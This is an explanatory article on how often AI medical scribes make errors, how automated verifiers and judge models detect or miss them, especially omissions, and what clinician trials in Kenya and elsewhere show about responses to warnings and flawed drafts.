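Flags are less often correct when errors are rarer, so a company that improves its scribe's drafts also has to reduce its detector's false alarms.

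In Abridge's system, the doctor doesn't have to read the false alarms, but they can damage the note. Suppose the false alarm rate is 5% and the second system recognises four out of five false alarms. The second system would still change or delete about 10 supported sentences in every 1,000, while correcting at most 14 unsupported ones.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) found this kind of damage in a similar system. GPT-5.4 answered questions about heart disease, and a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked each claim against passages from the ESC guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the claims that failed.

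The researchers audited all 606 claims the checker rejected on its first pass. Only 284 (47%) contradicted the guidelines, and 235 agreed with them. The others followed a different source or another version of the guidelines. After correction, 49 of the claims the checker still rejected were genuine errors, and the corrections had introduced 17 of these (35%). In some cases, the checker rejected a correct claim and the rewrite made it wrong.

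Correction still removed far more errors than it added. But the count of 49 leaves out wrong claims that the checker accepted. A doctor's blind review of 100 accepted claims suggests that about 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong.

A stronger checker would have helped. When GPT-5.4 repeated the checks, it rejected only 113 of the 235 sound claims and still rejected 234 of the 284 wrong ones. These rates may not apply to AI scribes, because guideline answers differ from visit notes. But Abridge and its competitors could run the same kind of audit.

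### What better prompts achieved

Developers can also reduce errors in the first draft. In a study from the British scribe company TORTUS, Asgari and colleagues tried this by changing the prompts.

*CREOLA*, TORTUS's account of the study, divides the unsupported sentences by type. Of these sentences, 43% were completely invented, 30% contradicted something said in the consultation, 17% mixed up unrelated topics, and 10% gave a cause without evidence. Major errors were most common in the plan, where they could directly affect treatment.

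In one series of prompt changes, major omissions fell from 61 to 0 and minor ones from 130 to 54, while unsupported sentences fell only from 4 to 3. In another series, major omissions fell from 24 to 10, minor ones from 114 to 74, and major unsupported sentences from 4 to 1.

The falls in omissions are too large to be due to chance alone, but the fall from four major errors to one could be. If the two prompts were equally likely to cause major errors, five errors would split at least this favourably about 19% of the time. TORTUS also picked this comparison from a larger set of experiments, which makes a lucky result more likely. Yet TORTUS's product page *The Shell* advertises a "75% major hallucination reduction", which matches the fall from four errors to one, and cites the journal that published the study.

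### TORTUS's automatic corrections

The Shell is TORTUS's system for correcting notes. TORTUS's *Hardening The Shell* gives the example of a patient who takes paracetamol "when needed" but whose draft note lists 500 mg twice daily. Verifiers find the unsupported passage, and the software then deletes or edits it. The simplest mode deletes everything the verifiers reject. The other modes are meant to keep more of the content by editing it, and the verifiers check each edit before the software applies it.

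TORTUS ran The Shell on more than 150,000 consultations whose notes had at least one flagged passage, without changing the notes that doctors received. The Shell removed 92.7% of the 193,410 flagged passages and cleared every flag from 81% of the notes. The share of all notes without flags, including those that had none to begin with, rose from about a third to over 86%.

These numbers are much larger than those Abridge published, and they come from real consultations. But the same verifiers found the errors and judged the corrections, so the 92.7% measures how often they no longer flagged an error after correction, and it leaves out errors they can't recognise. TORTUS says the verifiers don't yet reliably detect some subtler problems, such as confused timing and contradictions within a note.

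TORTUS doesn't give a false alarm rate either, but its figures suggest that false alarms could be common. It flagged about 0.9 passages per note across all notes, around twice the 0.42 unsupported sentences per note that clinicians found in the earlier study. If the true error rate was the same in both sets of notes, about half of the flags were wrong. However, real consultations may produce more errors than mock ones, or their notes may have been longer.

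TORTUS says that deleting flagged passages carries no risk of introducing new errors, but a deletion can turn an unsupported claim into an omission. If the software deletes the sentence about paracetamol, the note may no longer mention that the patient takes it.

TORTUS also compared its scribe with three others on 50 general practice consultations. It reports that 86% of its notes had no unsupported content, compared with 74% for Tandem, 66% for Heidi and 36% for Nabla. The gap between TORTUS and Tandem is only six notes. If TORTUS scored the notes with the verifiers that The Shell uses, its own notes had an advantage, because The Shell had already removed the unsupported claims those verifiers could detect.

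### Silent corrections and visible flags

TORTUS argues that flagging errors for busy clinicians to fix only adds to their work. This is a good reason to correct clear mistakes silently, especially if many flags would be false alarms. For example, a doctor doesn't need to know that the first draft said Prozac when the patient clearly ended up saying Lexapro.

But the patient in that example was unsure what he was taking, and the corrected sentence hides this. A doctor who saw a flag might check the prescription. Silently deleting a claim is even riskier than replacing it, because the doctor may notice a wrong replacement but would see no sign of a wrong deletion in the note.

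Another approach lets the doctor edit a list of facts before the software writes the note. *FactsR* (Hansen, Krogsbøll and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the company Corti that lists short facts during the consultation, such as "diarrhea five times daily for 10 days". One model drafts the facts, another checks them against the transcript and a third revises those that fail. The doctor can delete or add facts, and the software writes the note from the final list.

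The researchers tested this on 57 mock consultations. They simulated the doctor's edits by deleting facts from the list that weren't in a doctor's written note and adding facts from the note that the list lacked. These edits raised coverage of the note from 81% to 93%, after an adjustment for content that nobody had said aloud. The researchers acknowledge that the test is circular, because the note supplied both the edits and the standard for judging them. The edits also take work, averaging 6.3 deletions and 4.1 additions per note.

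The study also gives a reason not to delete every statement the transcript doesn't support. About 97% of the statements in an ordinary AI scribe's notes matched the transcript, compared with 92% in the doctors' own notes. Some of the mismatches were probably mistakes by the model that compared the texts, but doctors also write down things they saw or concluded without saying them aloud.

The software could use Abridge's two scales to help decide which corrections to show the doctor. It could silently fix minimal errors and clear contradictions, such as when the note names the wrong antidepressant but the patient is sure of the right one. It could flag questionable inferences and any major claim that it can't settle from the transcript. It could also keep deleted sentences where the doctor can restore them.

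## Errors left in commercial scribes' notes, and why omissions escape automated checks

Abridge and TORTUS tested their checks on their own scribes, and neither published a false alarm rate. In *One note in three* (August 2026), an outside study of three commercial scribes, Fox and colleagues found at least one confirmed error in 31.3% of the notes. In a companion paper, they tested whether judge models can detect such errors, and the models did badly on omissions.

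The researchers work at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI systems, so they have a commercial interest in showing that scribes need outside evaluation. They released their prompts and findings, so others can repeat the count on other products. They don't name the three scribes, referring to them only as A, B and C.

### How the researchers counted errors

The scribes wrote up 142 consultations, none of which involved a real patient. Fifty-seven were recordings of UK doctors with actors playing the patients, 45 were simulated outpatient visits from the United States, and the researchers wrote the other 40. Scribes B and C worked from audio. Scribe A worked from the transcript and produced two notes per consultation, in different formats. Three notes are missing, one from B and one from each of A's formats, which leaves 565.

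Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times, looking for a different kind of error in eleven of the searches and for any other error in the remaining one. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each compared each of these 5,898 with the full note and transcript, under instructions to reject any candidate they could justify rejecting. GPT-5.4 settled their disagreements. This panel upheld 618 candidates.

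Some of the 618 errors are repeats, because two searches could find the same one. One grouping reduces them to about 265 distinct errors. They appeared in 177 notes, a rate of 31.3% (95% interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The rates for the three scribes were 21%, 40% and 42%, but Fox and colleagues warn against ranking the products. Scribe A, which had the lowest rate, had no speech to recognise.

None of the scribes had access to a patient record. In a clinic, software often fills in the patient's name, sex and visit date from the EHR. When the researchers excluded invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error fell to 24.8%. This figure is only a rough guide to the error rate in clinical use, because access to a record might not prevent all of the excluded errors and might prevent others, such as mistakes in the medicines list.

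Two clinicians checked samples of the panel's work. A physician who co-wrote the study agreed with 20 of 21 errors the panel had upheld, and an independent clinician agreed with all 12 in a separate sample. But the samples also included 13 candidates that the panel had rated important but rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine errors. They therefore accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw. The samples are too small and one-sided to show whether nearly all the items were real errors or clinicians tend to agree with any suspected error they are asked to check.

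### Unknown details filled in

The five largest groups of errors make up more than half of the 618.

| Kind of error | Findings | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing allergies and medicines | 111 | 33 | The doctor allows two 500 mg paracetamol tablets per dose, and the note gives 500 mg |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | The patient's name is inaudible, and the note calls the patient "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand |
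| Diagnosis left out | 53 | 22 | The doctor suggests gastroenteritis, and the note contains only the advice that followed |
| Invented calendar dates | 44 | 17 | The patient says "yesterday", and the note gives 9 August 2026 |
| Examination recorded for a telephone call | 42 | 10 | The doctor says an examination isn't possible, and the note describes a rash under "physical examination" |

In the telephone errors, scribes B and C both turned the patient's own account into examination findings. These errors are serious because a later reader will assume that the doctor saw or felt what the note describes. The 42 findings are about 13 distinct errors, and the researchers can't give a rate because they don't know how many of the other consultations took place by telephone.

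In many of the errors, the scribe lacked a fact and wrote a plausible one. It could have abstained on that detail by leaving a gap or marking the item for the doctor. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who trusted the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. The researchers didn't count how often the scribes marked a detail as unknown, so the study doesn't show how common this guessing is.

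A grounding check should be able to catch many of these inventions, because nothing in the transcript supports them. Other errors need closer reading, because the words in the note do appear in the transcript. One doctor proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace, but the note recorded that the thumb splint had been applied. Other notes recorded an ECG as already done by staff when the patient still had to book it, and a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions.

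### One change of instruction

The 31.3% rate depends heavily on how strict the reviewers were. To measure this, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 review the 1,295 candidate errors in 115 of the notes again under a lenient instruction, which told it to uphold anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before signing, including minor or arguable points. The model, the notes and the transcripts stayed the same.

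| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one upheld error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 settling disagreements | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The lenient review upheld every error the panel had upheld and added 889 more. Using GPT-5.5 alone would have doubled the share of notes with an error. Combining the two models made little difference to the count.

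The strict count estimates how many notes contain an error that is hard to defend, and the lenient count estimates how many a careful reader would want to edit, so neither gives the one true rate. The clinicians' verdicts on the 13 rejected candidates suggest that doctors' standard is closer to the lenient count. If the panel should have accepted all 1,697 candidates that it rated important but rejected, the total would be nearly four times as high.

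The instructions reviewers receive also change how the products compare. Under the strict instruction, the share of candidate errors upheld was 4.5 times as high for the worst scribe as for the best. Under the lenient one, it was 1.2 times as high, and Scribes B and C swapped places in the ranking. A hospital therefore can't compare error rates from two companies unless both used the same reviewers and instructions.

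Other research from 2025 and 2026 had similar results. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, for example, a judge rejected far fewer claims when told to accept reasonable inferences. Fox and colleagues also cite two studies by Bergman and colleagues, who work for a scribe company. In one, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI-written notes, while unaided clinicians found them in 6.2%. In the other, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement.

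Another company study, by Palm and colleagues, reported hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. Fox and colleagues had no doctor-written notes for comparison, so their census can't show whether the scribes make more errors than the doctors they assist.

### Why other audits find mostly omissions

Omissions made up 23% of the errors in the census but most of the errors in several earlier audits. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, had medical residents read scripts based on 11 real visits aloud to two commercial scribes and then look for errors in the notes. The residents found 127 errors in 31 of the 44 notes. Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, graded notes from five scribes against lists of key elements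 for 14 simulated visits.

| Audit | Reviewers | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues, product A | Residents who had played the doctor | 83% |
| Biro and colleagues, product B | Residents who had played the doctor | 54% |
| Anderson and colleagues | Graders with a list of key elements | 76% |
| Fox and colleagues | A strict panel of judge models | 23% |

Part of the gap comes from the panel's strictness. The panel upheld 32.2% of the suspected errors in doses and measurements and 24.6% of the suspected fabrications, but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions. A model can check a dose by comparing two numbers, but deciding whether a missing fact belonged in the note takes judgement, so a model told to reject whatever it defensibly can will reject most omissions. If the panel had upheld candidates from the omission search at the same rate as fabrications, omissions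 would have made up roughly 45% of the total.

The panel also rejected an omission if the fact appeared anywhere else in the note. This explained 10 of the 40 rejected omissions that the researchers examined. In another 26, the panel considered the omitted fact unimportant or unnecessary in that kind of note.

The products themselves also differ. In the study by Biro and colleagues, the same reviewers assessed both scribes, and the omission shares were still 29 percentage points apart. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026) tested a scribe with a camera in simulated interviews about patients' medicines. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, and 10 of these errors (22%) were omissions, almost the same share as in the census. The share was probably low here because the camera supplied details that nobody said aloud, since Fox and colleagues report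 that audio alone produced far more omissions in that study.

The results are closer when notes are counted instead of errors. According to Fox and colleagues, physicians in Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, assessed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and reported accidental omissions in 18%. The census found omissions in 15.4% of notes. The agreement may be partly coincidence, because the two methods otherwise have little in common.

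A note can look good despite an omission. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (2025) found deleted words or omissions with all six primary care scribes it tested, but rated every scribe's notes good or excellent. Biro and colleagues suggest that omissions may be the hardest errors for clinicians to find, because noticing them requires remembering what was said, whereas a wrong statement is visible on the page. An automated check that could find omissions would therefore be especially useful.

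### A test with one known error per note

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built 500 pairs of notes to test such checks. Each pair has a clean note and a copy with one error. The main test used 495 of the pairs. The error is a missing fact in 293 of them and an added or altered fact in the other 202.

The researchers couldn't use doctors' own notes as the clean versions. They used language models to audit 98 reference notes from two public collections, and every note differed materially from its transcript, by 7 to 11 points on average. So they had a model list the facts in each transcript, repaired the notes until they contained those facts, and then removed or changed one fact at a time.

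Removing a fact completely was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared more than once in the clean note. A panel of models rejected 44% of the attempts at complete removal, mostly because some trace of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally.

The researchers then tested eight versions of a judge model, one for each combination of three two-way choices. The judge checked only whether the transcript supported the note, or also checked whether the note left out anything important. It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. It judged each note once or eight times.

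The main measure was how often a judge rated the flawed note worse than the same note without the error, with ties counting as half, so chance is 0.5. The eight judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when content had been added or altered, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when a fact had been left out.

In practice, a judge has only one note and no clean version to compare it with, which makes the task harder. Two of the yes-or-no judges flagged about 41% of the notes with omissions, but they also flagged 32% of the clean notes. None of the eight judges could separate the two groups at a false alarm rate of 10% or less.

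### Why asking what is missing doesn't work

Suppose a patient says she is allergic to clindamycin, an antibiotic, but the draft note wrongly lists a penicillin allergy. A judge model can check that statement against the transcript and find the conflict. If the note doesn't mention allergies at all, there is no statement to check. To detect the omission, the judge has to work out what the note should contain and compare that with what it does contain, and the prompt "Is anything missing?" doesn't include instructions for either step.

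Fox and colleagues connect this to AbsenceBench, a 2025 study of language models outside medicine. Language models use a mechanism called attention to pick out relevant parts of their input, but missing text leaves nothing to pick out. The models did much better when the researchers put placeholders where they had removed text. Placeholders can't help with a clinical note, because anyone who knew where to put one would already have found the omission.

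If this explanation is right, rewording the question should achieve little, and the results support this. The prompt for Composo's own commercial judge includes an instruction to ignore omissions. Deleting this instruction didn't help. Replacing it with an instruction to report important omissions raised detection from 16.4% to 25.6%, but the judge still flagged 12.1% of clean notes. Automated rewriting of the prompts produced no improvement that carried over to new notes.

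Related studies cited by Fox and colleagues mostly agree. DeLucia and colleagues found that judge models did little better than chance at assessing whether medical chatbots' answers were complete. Chen and colleagues found that models reviewing answer lists caught inserted items six to seven times as often as missing ones. In a study by Dahlberg and colleagues, a clinical judge reacted about half as strongly to deletions as to changes. Hussain and colleagues found the opposite pattern in chatbot replies about mental health, but they used a different task and measure.

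A stronger judge might also reduce the problem. The main results come from one GPT-family model with its reasoning turned off. Letting the model reason raised one judge's score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked once for a score with minimal reasoning, still did far better on added or altered content (0.96) than on omissions (0.68). But it flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions and only 2% of the clean ones. None of the eight GPT judges came close to that. The imbalance seems general, but its practical effect depends on the model.

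### Listing the facts before reading the note

The researchers' remedy is to turn the open question into many specific ones. Their pipeline works in four steps:

1. A language model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript, without seeing the note. It finds about 39 on average.
2. Another model removes duplicates and unsupported facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
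3. A judge model looks for each fact in the note and marks it as fully present, partly present or absent. The software then checks the absent ones again.
4. The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

For the patient with the clindamycin allergy, part of the result might look like this:

| Fact from the transcript | Grade | In the note? |
|---|---|---|
| Allergic to clindamycin | Critical | Absent |
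| Sore throat for three days | Supporting | Present |
| Works as a teacher | Peripheral | Absent |

The allergy triggers a flag and the job doesn't. The doctor sees which fact is missing and can correct the note in seconds.

The final rule, which is based on critical facts, caught 20.6% of the notes with omissions. Flagging notes with a low share of facts present caught 7.6%, using the same verdicts and the same false alarm rate of 2.1%. The share is less effective because one missing fact out of 38 lowers it by less than 3 percentage points, and clean notes also leave out some facts. It averaged 95.3% in clean notes and 92.9% in notes with an omission.

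When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list of facts but still asked for one overall score, its result on omissions rose only from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking about each fact separately raised it to 0.79.

The second method puts the same procedure into a single prompt. The prompt-rewriting software had written instructions to list the transcript's facts and check each one, but the model could not work through them with its reasoning turned off. With reasoning turned on, it usually gave clean notes a score of 10, so the researchers flagged anything lower. They ran the prompt three times per note and took the majority result.

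| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Clean notes that it flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Reported cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the doctor sees | The missing fact and its grade | A score below 10 |

The pipeline and the single prompt both miss most omissions. The single prompt finds more and costs less, but it leaves the doctor to search the whole transcript for what is missing. If 15.4% of notes had an omission, as in the census, about 62% of the pipeline's flags and 52% of the single prompt's would be right. The pipeline's flags seem more useful to a busy doctor, but the single prompt may be better for a company that wants to send doubtful drafts back for rewriting.

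The pipeline also can't replace a grounding check, because a note can contain an invented statement and still include every listed fact. It scored only 0.66 on added or altered content, below all eight ordinary judges. The single prompt scored 0.98.

One objection is that the pipeline resembles the way the researchers built the test, since both start from a list of facts in the transcript. Their best answer is that a simpler fact-checking method, which used different prompts and a different model to list the facts, ranked flawed notes below clean ones about as well. They also asked a physician to judge ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed. The physician, who was the author who had designed the pipeline, wasn't told which verdict came from which system and sided with the pipeline every time.

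The same physician regraded ten facts that had triggered the pipeline's flags, and considered only one critical at first but six after a second look with more context. All ten were clinically relevant, but the word "critical" may overstate their urgency.

### When the fact appears somewhere else

Both methods fail when a fact is missing from the section where it belongs but appears elsewhere in the note. Suppose a doctor presses on a patient's abdomen and finds a sign of gallbladder inflammation. The draft leaves this out of the examination section but mentions it in the assessment as a reason for the diagnosis. The pipeline checks whether the fact is anywhere in the note, so it doesn't flag the omission.

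The test set has 57 notes like this. The pipeline flagged none of them, and the single prompt flagged four (7%), about the same as its false alarm rate on clean notes.

These notes may not need a flag, since the information is still there. In 37 of 61 such pairs in the full set, the surviving mention was in the assessment or plan, where a doctor who read the whole note would find it. But in 55 of the 61, it was under a different heading from the original. The different heading could matter for an allergy, because someone prescribing in a hurry may look only at the allergy list, but it matters much less for a symptom.

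Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section of a note separately, so that software could report a fact as misplaced instead of missing, but they haven't tested this. The method would need rules about which facts belong in which section, and it could raise many false alarms in notes that are brief but adequate.

### The same methods on commercial scribes' notes

The researchers also ran both methods on 261 notes from the census, of which 87 had a confirmed omission and 174 had no confirmed error. In this test, they ran the single prompt only once per note.

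| | Notes with a confirmed omission that it flagged | Notes without a confirmed error that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Both methods flagged far more notes than in the main test. The pipeline found an average of 2.0 absent facts per note, up from 1.1, because the scribes' notes were less complete throughout. At the census's omission rate, fewer than a third of either method's flags would be correct. This estimate is probably too low, because the panel was strict and some of the "false alarms" may be real omissions that the panel rejected or the searches missed.

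The single prompt worked better with a lower cut-off. Flagging only scores below 8 flagged 32.2% of the notes with omissions and 5.2% of the others, but the researchers chose this cut-off using the same notes. A clinic would have to set its own, ideally for each scribe, because the single prompt's false alarm rate at the higher cut-off ranged from 30% to 71% across the three products.

The pipeline flagged 45 of the 87 notes with a confirmed omission. The most encouraging result is that in 34 of those notes it named what appeared to be the same missing fact that the panel had confirmed. The figure of 34 is approximate because a simple word comparison determined the matches.

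### CARE: flagging sentences in the source

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) handles the trade-off between missed errors and false alarms differently, with software that lets a hospital choose how many errors it will tolerate and then flags as much text as needed to stay within that limit. The software marks unsupported sentences in the summary in red and important source sentences that the summary seems to omit in blue, with a separate threshold for each kind of flag.

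For unsupported sentences, a judge model, GPT-5-mini, rates the support for each sentence five times, and CARE flags those with a low average. The developers set the threshold on n past summaries with known errors. If k of them contain at least one unsupported sentence that CARE fails to flag, the threshold is acceptable when

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the chosen limit. With 350 past summaries and a limit of 15%, k can be at most 51, because 52/351 is 14.8% and 53/351 is 15.1%. The added 1 stands for the new summary, as in COMPOSER's p-value, and the method likewise assumes that new cases resemble the old ones.

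CARE needs two thresholds for omissions, because it should show a source sentence only if the sentence is both important and missing from the summary. Bedi and colleagues found that the two thresholds have to be set together. When they set the importance threshold first and then added an untested threshold for missing content, CARE failed to show 19% to 50% of the omissions, depending on the dataset, although the limit was 15%. The second threshold had removed sentences that the first calculation counted as shown.

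With both thresholds set properly, CARE stayed within its limits on average in all five datasets and found about 90% of the omitted sentences. That is far higher than the pipeline's 24.6%, but CARE also shows the reader much more text. On the simulated US visits that Fox and colleagues also used, it marked 15 of the 52 sentences in an average transcript. The published rates imply that only about a third of the marked sentences were true omissions.

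For long hospital records, CARE marked 62% to 66% of the source, or about 236 sentences for an average discharge summary in one dataset. Checking that much highlighted text would probably save a doctor little time over reading the record. The threshold only partly explains this result. GPT-5, which supplied the answers used for calibration, had classed 61% of the source sentences in that dataset as important omissions. The summaries were a tenth as long as the records, and few summaries that short could meet such a standard.

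The guarantee also holds only for errors as GPT-5 defines them. When Bedi and colleagues applied the same thresholds to 15 of the simulated visits that two clinicians had labelled, CARE failed to show 6.7% of the omissions by one clinician's standard, well within the 15% limit, and 21.0% by the other's, well over it. The sample is small, but it shows that disagreements about what counts as an error affect the statistical guarantee as well as the census.

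Three clinicians tried CARE in 75 reviews, about half of them with its flags and half without. They highlighted 50.4% of the omissions without flags and 60.3% with them, an increase that could be due to chance. Counting omissions that CARE flagged but the clinicians did not highlight raises the figure with flags to 79.0%. Reviews with flags took no longer, at about 11 minutes each. According to software that relabeled the edited summaries, the number of omissions fell by a similar amount with and without CARE.

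## What clinicians do with warnings and with flawed drafts

When clinicians tried CARE, they failed to highlight nearly a fifth of the omissions even though the software had marked them. Some of the best evidence on how clinicians respond to warnings during real visits comes from Kenya, where a language model checks their work as they type.

### AI Consult's three colours

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and often have no senior colleague to consult. Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its EHR to check the officers' decisions. Whenever an officer finishes an entry, such as the history, the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

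Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing, though she can leave her entry unchanged. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives the example of a patient with tonsillitis whose blood test also showed anaemia. The clinician had left the anaemia out of the diagnosis and added it after the software flagged it.

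The colours rate the clinician's entries, not the model's confidence in its own advice, so a mistaken red warning looks the same as a sound one. AI Consult is therefore not a self-check like RadFlag or VeriFact, but the developers of all three have to decide how serious a problem must be before the software interrupts, whether the clinician can dismiss the warning, and what happens if she does.

### Red warnings left unresolved

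Between January and April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran without displaying anything, so researchers could count the warnings these clinicians would have received. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compares nearly 40,000 visits. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from 5,666 of these visits.

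From March onwards, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than those without it. That is one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that the raters found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

In the first month, the effect had been much smaller. Penda counted a visit as "left in red" if the last check in any category was still red. Clinicians in both groups left 35% to 40% of visits in red that month, so a pop-up they had to acknowledge made little difference to what they did next. Penda's managers reviewed the red warnings and found that most were sound.

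The managers then told clinicians how their left-in-red rates compared with their colleagues', and respected peers coached them every week. They also asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because a warning about a medicine comes too late if the patient has already collected it. Engineers had meanwhile cut the average response time to under three seconds. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13%, and the reduction in diagnostic errors grew from 6% to 16%.

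Coaching probably explains much of the improvement, but the study can't separate its effect from that of faster software or growing familiarity. The 20% is also less impressive than it looks, because about 35% of visits still began with a red warning in some category, so clinicians may have been clearing fewer than half of them. The clinicians who ignored the most warnings improved at first but were getting worse again by the end.

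The share of visits that began with a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and barely changed among those without it. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes. Clinicians may also have learned what to record in their notes. Missing vital signs trigger a red warning, for example, and the raters saw only the notes, so fuller notes could reduce both the warnings and the rated errors without any change in care. Fuller notes can't be the whole explanation, because the raters also found fewer wrong medicines.

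OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the raters, so the results needed a more independent test, which soon followed.

### The randomised trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult from April to July 2025. They enrolled 9,691 patients and included 9,347 in the main analysis. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and some of the researchers worked at Penda.

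Experts who didn't know which officers had AI Consult reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds that they considered the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). Treatment failure included death and symptoms that had not cleared up.

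After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, although the raw rate was slightly higher. This can happen when the two groups come from different mixes of clinics. Suppose that treatment fails for 4% of patients at one clinic and 1% at another, and that the tool lowers these rates to 3% and 0.8%. If the first clinic treats 70% of the AI group but only 30% of the control group, the overall rates are 2.3% with the tool and 1.9% without it, even though the tool helped at both clinics.

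The trial's groups were unbalanced by clinic. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the control group, while another supplied 2% and 13%. The adjusted comparison is therefore the better one, but its 95% interval runs from 45% lower odds of treatment failure to 8% higher. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant. The trial didn't show that the tool made recovery more or less likely.

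### How both results can hold

Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician decides. Trial co-author Alastair Denniston explains in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many of these conditions clear up by themselves, so even much better clinical reasoning may change outcomes very little.

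A rough calculation suggests that reducing treatment errors would prevent few treatment failures. If an error doubles a patient's risk of treatment failure, and 57% of visits have an error, as in the 2025 study, then an overall failure rate of 2.0% implies a risk of about 1.3% without an error and twice that with one. Reducing the share of visits with an error to 49% would lower the overall failure rate to 1.9%, or about one fewer failure per 1,000 patients. That would be four or five fewer failures in the trial's whole AI group.

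The trial could not have detected such a small effect. Its estimates range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Bilal Mateen, another co-author, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to find a meaningful difference.

Clinicians also often followed the advice only in part. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the trial and rated the model's output definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 72% of these responses unjustified. Unlike the 2025 rollout, the trial added no incentives to act on the warnings.

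Better ratings may also reflect better notes more than better care. The trial found no significant difference in the correct use of antibiotics, in new diagnoses of high blood pressure or in the care of malnourished children, though some of these comparisons involved few patients. But spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 cost of running the model.

The control group may also have benefited from the tool. Half of Penda's clinicians had used AI Consult until days before the trial began. If some of them then worked in the control group, anything they had learned from the tool would have reduced the difference between the groups.

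### Drafts with planted errors

AI Consult checks what a clinician has written, but clinicians have to check the notes that AI scribes write and automatic replies to patients' messages. Experiments with planted errors suggest that this is difficult.

*Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare* (Biro and Ratwani) describes a 2025 experiment in which 20 primary care physicians edited 18 drafted replies to patients' messages. Four drafts contained errors, including outdated vaccination advice and a failure to mention possible diabetic ketoacidosis, which needs urgent treatment. The physicians missed about two thirds of the errors, and only one caught them all.

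PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the errors in each flawed draft. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. The experiment used only four flawed drafts, so it can't give a precise rate of missed errors in everyday use. It does show that requiring review of every draft, as the NHS England guidance does, is weak protection when the draft reads well.

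Reviewers catch errors more easily in some kinds of text than in others. *For the record*, a review of speech software in dentistry and other healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often makes a sentence look odd, whereas a language model's mistakes usually read naturally. The same paper reports that editing an AI scribe's draft took about four and a half minutes in simulations. A doctor with ten-minute appointments can't spend that long on every note.

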